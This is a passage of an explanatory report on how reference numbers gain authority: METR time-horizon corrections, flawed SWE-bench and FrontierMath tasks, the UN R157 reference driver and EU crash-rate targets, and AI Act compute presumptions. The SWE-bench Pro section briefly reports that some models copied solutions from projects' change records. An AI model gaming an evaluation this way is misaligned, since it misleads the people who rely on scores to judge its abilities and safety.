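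| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the share with measured human completion times fell from 43% to 16%. The other 26 long tasks have only estimated times, and they matter most for the strongest models.

The new doubling time means that horizons grew about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, although both calculations used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It accepted a small change in what it was measuring to get a better set of tasks. The longer trend, a doubling about every seven months since 2019, stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old figures for the earliest models.

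In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The method had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest ones, and a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

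METR also tried other reasonable methods, most of which reduced the recent figures further. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, the results were:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
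| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row is odd because better performance produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted curve. If the model had passed them all, the curve would be steeper and would fall to 50% at a shorter task length.

The correction for errors in the human times is very uncertain. METR found that about 80% of single human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. METR can't rule out a correction of zero or one as large as 60%.

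The drop in the last row comes mainly from RE-Bench. All five of its tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would have needed them under the first two methods but not the other two. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative results fall inside them. One of the original paper's main authors had already warned in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The evidence that horizons are growing quickly is much stronger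 than the evidence that a particular model has passed a given number of hours.

### Errors in the SWE-bench tests

A reference score can also be wrong because the benchmark contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger benchmark, after three engineers reviewed each one. A model has to fix a program without seeing the automated tests that will check its work. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements, and OpenAI used them to track abilities under its Preparedness Framework.

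Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the benchmark caused this. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test, for example, rejected any program without a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

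The 59.4% applies only to problems OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them, so it can't be extended to all 500. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so the slowdown was weak evidence that their abilities had stopped improving.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. Versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions, sometimes word for word. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so no simple adjustment can recover the true score. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

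OpenAI then also audited SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only about 73% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions, but by the same count only 4.1% of tasks had this problem, which would explain at most about half of the gap. Lucky guesses or leaked answers may account for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis,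 a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI attributes the faults to the tasks' origins. Programmers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions, and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution. OpenAI uses benchmark results when deciding whether to release a model, so it warns that flawed benchmarks can distort the evidence that the model is safe.

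### The correction of FrontierMath

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, after a human review, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

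The first estimate was probably so low because a reviewer can easily miss a mistake in a problem that takes a specialist hours to solve. OpenAI notes that better models now make these mistakes easier to find. An error rate from a review is better treated as a minimum, since it counts only the errors the reviewers noticed.

The correction undermines at least one earlier conclusion. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that models had solved 57% of the problems in the first three tiers at least once, and estimated that repeated attempts would bring this to no more than 70%. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30% to errors in the problems, which it considered a cautious allowance, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for current models. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors could account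 for the whole 30%. Models may have solved some of the flawed problems, so this doesn't prove that every sound problem was within reach, but the 20% estimate no longer has much support.

Comparisons between models seem to have been more reliable than the scores themselves. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

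The human baseline has the same problem as the old model scores, because the MIT competition took place before the corrections. A team that solved a problem correctly would still have lost the point if the answer key was wrong, so the human scores may be too low. The old human range of 30% to 50% is therefore not directly comparable with a new model's score on the corrected benchmark.

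## How were the reference driver and crash-rate targets for automated cars derived?

Human baselines for language models come from people who took a test, but regulators of automated cars can't put volunteers through real collisions, so they use a mathematical model of a driver. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, publishes the model's reaction times and braking forces, which lets outsiders run it on a computer and check how it behaves. In 2022 the EU added a target for deaths per hour of driving, but gave much less explanation for it.

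### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself until it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over. According to the text on MarkLines, an automotive information service, the regulation at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. *UN R157* (2022), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, records that in June 2022 the UN forum for these rules raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

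For some situations, the regulation specifies exactly which collisions the system must avoid. In all others, according to the original text on the legal database Lexploria, the system must reduce risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex contains a model of how such a driver responds, for example when another car cuts in from the next lane:

| Part of the response | Value |
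|---|---|
| Sideways drift that the driver ignores | Up to 0.375 m from the centre of the other car's lane |
| Time to recognise the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| Time to collision at which the driver brakes | Less than 2 s |
| Time for the brakes to reach full force | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 7.6 m/s², or about 0.774 g |

Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the gap is 30 m and closes at 15 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds.

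Regulators published the reference driver model without the measurements behind it. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for the model's values. They found some background in a 2022 document from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association.

The braking value also implies a good road surface. A car can brake at 0.774 g only if the friction coefficient between tyre and road is at least 0.774, which is normal on dry asphalt but impossible on ice.

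### When the car must avoid a collision

Cut-ins have their own rule. The automated car must avoid a collision if, when the other car has moved about 30 cm into its lane,

time to collision > relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term accounts for braking. A car that closes on another at speed v and brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to match the other car's speed, and dividing that distance by v gives v/12 seconds. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a relative speed of 20 m/s, the threshold is about 1.67 + 0.35 = 2.02 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 40 m. At that speed, the automated car must not hit a slower car that pulls in 45 m ahead, but the formula does not require it to avoid one that pulls in 35 m ahead.

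GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists two papers from the drafting of the rule. One is a German paper on the motivation for the cut-in requirements, dated 10 February 2020, and the other is a paper on avoidance criteria from OICA, the international carmakers' association, dated two days later. A year afterwards, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Korea's delegate said that the regulation took its reference deceleration values from the UN's braking rules for cars. That may be where the 6 m/s² figure comes from, in which case it reflects what brakes can do rather than how drivers use them.

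For fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses the same kind of formula with a shorter delay. It assumes the vehicle takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking force. It counts only half of the 0.3 seconds because the vehicle is already slowing down while the force builds, so the total allowance is 0.25 seconds.

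| Relative speed | UN rule | EU rule | EU rule with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The last column is higher because the EU assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² when passengers could fall over. The formula therefore doesn't require a shuttle with standing passengers to avoid some cars that a robotaxi must avoid. The EU rule applies in all weather, and no car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so a manufacturer probably has to keep its vehicles off icy roads.

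The UN rule is close to what the reference driver could manage, at least in an ordinary cut-in. If a car 1.9 m wide moves sideways at 1 m/s in a lane 3.5 m wide, the reference driver notices it about 0.73 seconds before it is 30 cm over the line, so 0.42 seconds of the reaction time remain at that point. At a relative speed of 20 m/s, this driver would need a time to collision of about 2.04 seconds to avoid a crash, nearly the same as under the rule. At 10 m/s the driver would need 1.38 seconds, while the rule requires the automated car to avoid a crash with 1.18.

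The cut-in rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. With the same widths, a car that moves sideways at more than about 1.5 m/s crosses the line too soon for the rule to apply. The automated car then only has to do as well as a competent and careful driver, so the accuracy of the driver model matters a great deal.

### The reference driver in 38 near-crashes

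The regulation now contains two models of this driver. The first either does nothing or brakes fully. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, because a careful driver often eases off before a situation becomes an emergency. It predicts the paths of both cars and scores the danger between 0 and 1. It brakes gently at first, at up to 4 m/s², and then at up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rival model from Mobileye, uses more elaborate rules but, like the first model, assumes all-or-nothing braking.

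Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. The recordings came from a study that had fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers reconstructed each event, removed the human driver's braking and let each model brake instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

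The first model crashed in three of the events. It braked later than the person had in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and its median delay was half a second. The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model isn't competent and careful in an emergency. All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast. A person reacts faster to a car that swerves in than to one that drifts across, but the model takes 1.15 seconds to react in both cases. Quick cut-ins are also the most likely to fall outside the cut-in formula, so the regulation relies on the reference driver where it performs worst.

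The sample is too small to show how often the model fails. Three crashes in 24 events is 13%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The researchers also chose only events in which the human driver had avoided crashing, which guaranteed the humans a perfect record. This probably matters less than it seems, since only three of the 685 events in the original selection were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and the study excluded events in which distraction had contributed. The researchers think that, on balance, the sample represents average drivers or somewhat worse ones. If they are right, a careful driver would have braked even earlier, which makes the first model look even worse by comparison.

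The two models err in opposite directions. A reference driver that is too slow lets a manufacturer describe a crash as unpreventable when ordinary people would have avoided it, while one that is too cautious may make the regulation require something no human could do.

An earlier study by Mattas and colleagues, who developed the fuzzy model, had also found that it often brakes for cars that never leave their lane. They defend the model on the grounds that regulators use it only to judge whether someone could have prevented a collision, not to drive a car in ordinary traffic. Olleja and colleagues reply that the two uses can't be fully separated. If the model slows down because another car wobbles, it may by luck avoid a collision from a sudden cut-in two seconds later, and the test will then count that collision as preventable. They recommend making the reaction depend on urgency, for instance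 on how fast the other car moves sideways. GlobalAutoRegs records that Russia's delegate questioned whether the regulation needed the appendix with the driver model at all.

The first model has another weakness that appears only at high speed. It waits until the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and the gradual build-up of braking costs it the equivalent of 0.3 seconds. In the remaining 1.7 seconds, braking at 7.6 m/s² can prevent a collision only if the relative speed is below

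2 × 7.6 × 1.7 ≈ 26 m/s

or about 93 km/h. This limit was irrelevant while the regulation allowed at most 60 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car that pulls out at 30 km/h exceeds it, and the reference driver will crash however far ahead the car was when it pulled out. Such cut-ins are rare, but a careful person who saw one coming would brake well before the last two seconds.

### One death in ten million hours

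A driver model can only cover situations that someone thought to simulate. To limit the risk from other situations, the EU regulation for fully automated vehicles requires a manufacturer to show that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", which means no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses its own criterion. A footnote gives the example of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

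The footnote attributes the figure to current accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU, but doesn't show the calculation. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the Joint Research Centre's guidance, don't show it either. A rough check is possible with round figures. If 20,000 people a year die on EU roads, and 280 million vehicles each spend 300 hours a year on the move, the rate is

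20,000 / (280 million × 300) ≈ 2.4 × 10^-7

deaths per hour. On these assumptions, the EU's figure has the right order of magnitude and is a little stricter than the average. It looks like another rounded power of ten, though one with a clearer link to harm than the compute thresholds have.

The word "indicative" gives manufacturers a lot of freedom. Ciuffo and colleagues call the footnote "merely one example" and allow a manufacturer to count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead, or to use injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts. If there are no data on a truly comparable service, the manufacturer can rely on expert judgement. The guidance is also voluntary.

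The choice of unit can change how safe a vehicle appears. A vehicle that just meets the hourly target causes five deaths per billion kilometres if it averages 20 km/h, but only one if it averages 100 km/h. Passengers might reasonably prefer the faster vehicle for a given trip, although both have the same death rate per hour.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for fewer road deaths, objected to this freedom before the EU adopted the regulation. It criticised the draft in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* (2022), and argued in the full submission that authorities should set acceptable safety levels, since manufacturers would otherwise set them for their own vehicles. The Commission left the choice with manufacturers. Ciuffo and colleagues give the best argument for that decision, which is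 that a single average for all EU traffic fits no particular vehicle or road. A manufacturer must also justify its criterion to the authority that approves the vehicle, but that authority has no binding figure to hold it to. The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy has the same problem.

### Thirty million hours without a death

Proving that a vehicle meets the target by driving it would take a very long time. If the true rate is r deaths per hour, the probability of no deaths in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-7, a manufacturer needs a T that would make a clean record only 5% likely at that rate:

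T = −ln(0.05) / 10^-7 ≈ 30 million hours

A single death raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If they all ran for 12 hours a day, they would together take about ten months to drive 30 million hours. A company with 500 vehicles would need almost 14 years.

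Even a vehicle whose true rate was half the target would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death. The company would need about 200 million hours to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the vehicle meets the target. Strictly, it would also have to start again after any major software update, because different software drove the earlier hours.

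Injuries are more common than deaths, so an injury rate takes less time to measure. If there were 50 injuries for every death, the equivalent target would be 5 × 10^-6 injuries per hour, and 600,000 hours without an injury would be enough. But injuries are a good proxy for deaths only if automated cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human-driven cars. A car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at high speed would look much safer than it is.

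Since the manufacturer needs evidence before it sells the vehicle, Ciuffo and colleagues describe ways to estimate the crash rate with less driving. The manufacturer can simulate many dangerous situations and weight each by how often it occurs on real roads. It can also replay recorded journeys with the new software and estimate how many collisions the vehicle would have had. Both methods depend on how realistic the simulation is, particularly for rare events.

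The manufacturer can also split a rare failure into more common ones. Suppose the camera misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the radar misses one in 1,000 of the obstacles that the camera misses. Both sensors then miss the same obstacle once in ten million hours. Testers can check the first figure in about 30,000 hours, and the second with about 3,000 obstacles. But if fog affects both sensors and the radar misses one in 20 of the obstacles that the camera misses, the failure rate is 50 times higher. The calculation is valid only if the testers measure the radar in conditions where the camera fails, or show that the two sensors fail independently.

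### Which people to compare with

The EU's target is based on average traffic, which includes drunk and reckless drivers. Regulation 157 uses a careful driver as its reference, and the EU regulation also tells manufacturers to take data on careful drivers into account where such data exist. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that the 10^-7 figure doesn't take careful drivers into account, and suggest that a manufacturer could set itself a stricter target to make up for this.

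The average death rate could be much higher than a careful driver's. In a hypothetical example, the most reckless tenth of driving causes 40% of deaths, so the rest has a death rate two-thirds of the average. An automated car that only matched the average would then kill people 50% more often than a careful driver. It would still save lives if its customers had been reckless drivers, but not if they had been careful ones.

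Ciuffo and colleagues would also compare vehicles that do similar work: a robotaxi with a taxi, a driverless shuttle with a bus, and an automated lorry with an ordinary one. This is sensible because a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different dangers. But narrower comparisons leave fewer accidents to count, and according to the guidance, sufficiently detailed data may not exist yet.

Accident records differ in what they include and in how many crashes go unreported, and underreporting affects minor collisions most. Suppose people have 40 minor collisions per million hours and the police record 20 of them, while an automated fleet has 30 and logs every one. The fleet has 25% fewer collisions than people, but appears to have 50% more when compared with police records. Deaths rarely go unrecorded, but they are too infrequent to show quickly which is safer, and Ciuffo and colleagues warn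 that drivers in fatal crashes are not representative of careful ones.

### What the 2026 UN rules keep

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The new regulation, number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for an identical set of rules under a separate agreement without mutual recognition. Under that agreement, each country must put the rules into effect through its own domestic process, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. In *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), WAM expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but the secretary of the working party behind them told AFP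 that he expected January 2027.

The new rules keep the reference driver as a principle. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January 2026 draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer demonstrates this with a safety case, which is a documented argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and report on how its vehicles perform after they go on sale.

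This approach appears to give manufacturers much of the responsibility for working out what a competent and careful driver would do, as the EU already did with the crash-rate target. They can use a better model than the two in Regulation 157, but ETSC's objection then applies to the driver as well as to the death rate. Their freedom will depend partly on the official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that still needed restructuring before the working party's meeting in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a May list of further work includes "system updates and thresholds".

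## How does a provisional number become authoritative?

The EU's target of one death in ten million hours for automated vehicles is only "indicative", and a manufacturer can replace it with its own criterion. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP for AI models has far more force because of the legal text around each number, although the published reasoning behind the FLOP threshold is thinner. A number can also gain force after publication, when standards bodies, legislators, buyers and programmers build on it.

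### The presumption in Articles 51 and 52

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official online text, as amended in July 2026), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". A model as capable as the most advanced ones counts as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has to produce evidence. If a model exceeds it, the developer has to show that the model isn't among the most advanced, whereas the Commission would otherwise have to show that it is.

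The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer notifying the Commission may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines place the burden of evidence on the developer. The developer should send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and preferably details of the model's size, data, training methods and expected tools. Developers can submit forecasts before training starts.

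The arguments must also "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that doesn't appear in Article 52. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, uses the same test, and companies have met it only in limited cases. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser fell outside the rules even though they met the user thresholds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the same presumption and lost in the EU's General Court in 2024.

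A developer can't avoid the extra duties by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The developer must comply with all the duties while it waits for an answer, and if the Commission accepts its argument, the duties end only on the day the developer is told. If the review takes six months and a newer model replaces this one after a year, the developer avoids the duties for at most six months. A developer whose argument is accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

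The argument should get easier to win over time, because the standard set by "the most advanced models" rises as those models improve. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. If the leading models use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer at 1.2 × 10^25, about a fortieth of that, has a decent case, while a developer at 2 × 10^26 does not. As the leading models use more compute, exceeding 10^25 becomes weaker evidence that a model is among them, but the presumption keeps its full legal force and each developer has to rebut it separately.

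The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which marks a model as general-purpose, appears only in the guidelines. These don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act based on them. A developer who disagrees with the figure can ignore it and argue the point in court later, but risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover if it loses, so most companies will presumably treat the figure as law.

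### Harmonised standards

A presumption can also help a company. Under the original text of the Act's Article 40, a system or model that conforms to a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces this text as *Article 40* on its website about the Act.

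The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write such a standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the result against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only after that publication. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting "essential requirements" and standards filling in the technical details.

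These details can include numbers that no legislator has voted on. Suppose a harmonised standard said that software for screening job applicants may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified people. The Act only requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company with an error rate of 1.9% would be presumed to comply, and a regulator who thought 2% far too lenient would have to rebut that presumption. A company at 2.1% wouldn't be breaking the law by missing the standard, which is voluntary, but it would have to prove by other means that its accuracy was appropriate. Few companies would choose to do that rather than lower their error rate by 0.1 percentage points.

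The EU's Court of Justice partly recognised this in 2016. In *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over stone that had damaged an Irish building, it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the presumption didn't bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract. A company that meets the published number and satisfies the regulator can therefore still lose a breach of contract claim brought by a customer.

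### Codes of practice

Harmonised standards take years to write, so the AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice in the meantime. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as adequate. The Code has less legal weight than a standard because it creates no presumption of conformity. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's warning that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the Commission repeated the warning in its July 2026 opinion on a separate code about labelling AI-generated content.

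Following the Code still has considerable practical advantages. The Commission will focus on checking whether companies that follow the Code comply with it, and may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Other companies have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission suggests that they provide a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with those in the Code, so even companies that refused to sign would measure themselves against it.

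Most of the large developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list. The AI Office has begun to use its new enforcement powers and, according to Mondaq, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some went to more than 30 companies that had neither published full summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

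The Code doesn't require signatories to apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This gives authority to a limit that rises whenever a developer anywhere releases a stronger open model, and the Commission doesn't have to approve the change.

Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a figure that a company picked for itself also becomes part of what the AI Office checks. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission, in its 2025 opinion, acknowledged that the Code lacks formal performance indicators and judged its reporting commitments adequate for now.

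The Commission could strengthen the Code by approving it through an implementing act. Under Article 56, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, this would give the Code "a general validity within the Union". CSET suggests that the Code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, could also shape what people expect of advanced developers worldwide.

### State laws that refer to NIST

Some American legislators have given legal effect to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few practices, such as developing AI intending to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This defence is probably unchanged, because the Texas legislature's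 next regular session is in January 2027.

The Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what a company in Texas must do to qualify for the legal defence without any vote in Texas. Because NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, the law backs no particular number and instead protects companies that have a sound process for choosing one.

Colorado went further by giving NIST's framework legal weight, but it has since reversed course. Its 2024 law required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take "reasonable care". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could show such care by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect. According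 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. It drops the duty of care and the requirement for a risk programme, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the affirmative defences have gone too. Companies have less need of a defence without the duty of care, but those that built a NIST programme mainly for Colorado have lost most of the legal benefit they expected.

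### Software settings and contracts

A number can also become authoritative without any law. Many programmers build classifiers with scikit-learn, a free software library. Its standard tools label an item positive when the estimated probability that it is positive is above 0.5. A developer who uses these tools to filter dangerous prompts gets that cut-off without choosing it.

As with a compute threshold, the right cut-off depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, the filter should block a prompt when its probability of being dangerous is above

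cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The default cut-off of 0.5 is right only if blocking a harmless prompt is as bad as letting a dangerous one through. If letting a dangerous prompt through is nine times as bad, the cut-off should be 0.1. A prompt with a 30% chance of being dangerous should then be blocked, but the default lets it through. The library's documentation explains how to adjust the cut-off. However, the program works without the adjustment, so a busy developer may never read that page.

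Contracts have a similar effect. If a city council accepts bids only for chatbots graded at least "Good" on MLCommons' benchmark, a supplier whose grade later falls could be in breach of contract. Another council may copy the clause without knowing why the first one chose "Good". The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers include a light version for AI systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, so a buyer can impose duties modelled on the Act where the Act doesn't require them.

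### How a caveat gets lost

Later writers often repeat a number without its qualifications. The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as "an indicative criterion" for general-purpose AI models, and give priority to what a model can actually do. Three days later, SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a news item for technology lawyers, omitted the first qualification. It stated that the guidance "defines general-purpose AI models as those trained with" more than that amount of compute and able to generate language, images or video. By 30 July, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) stated that such a model "is defined as any model" above the compute figure.

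Both understandably try to summarise a long document in one sentence, but a company that trained a speech-transcription model with 10^24 FLOP would wrongly conclude from SCL's sentence that the model was general-purpose.

The Code's warning about "conclusive evidence", which appears in the first of its specific objectives, has had a similar history. The Commission omits the warning from its web page about the Code and tells companies that they "can rely on this chapter to comply" with the rules on systemic risk. An online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, goes further and claims that regulators "will assume that providers following the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements". That is close to the effect of a harmonised standard, and the Code doesn't have that effect.

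A number can even stay in use after the document it came from is no longer in force. Someone who sees the threshold of 10^26 operations only in later state and foreign laws won't learn that the revoked American order used it as a stopgap.

### Why people keep to a stated number

Psychologists have found that people's estimates stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. This is called anchoring. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

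Arbitrary numbers can influence professionals too. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 9 proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 proposed about five.

Officials who review a compute threshold may be anchored in the same way, starting from the current figure rather than the evidence. Nobody knows how strong the effect would be, because these experiments involved quick individual judgements, whereas a regulator has months and a staff of experts. The current threshold also carries some information, unlike a dice roll, so staying near it is partly reasonable.

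People also tend to accept defaults. In an online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein (2003), *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people whether they would donate their organs. The share who agreed was 42% when participants had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Since participants could change the answer with a click, effort can't explain much of the difference.

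Another explanation is that people take a default as advice. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, with a contribution of 3% of pay. Many of them kept the 3% rate, although few employees who had joined earlier and chosen their own rate had picked it. A developer who sees a cut-off of 0.5 or a pass mark of 90% may likewise assume that an expert worked it out.

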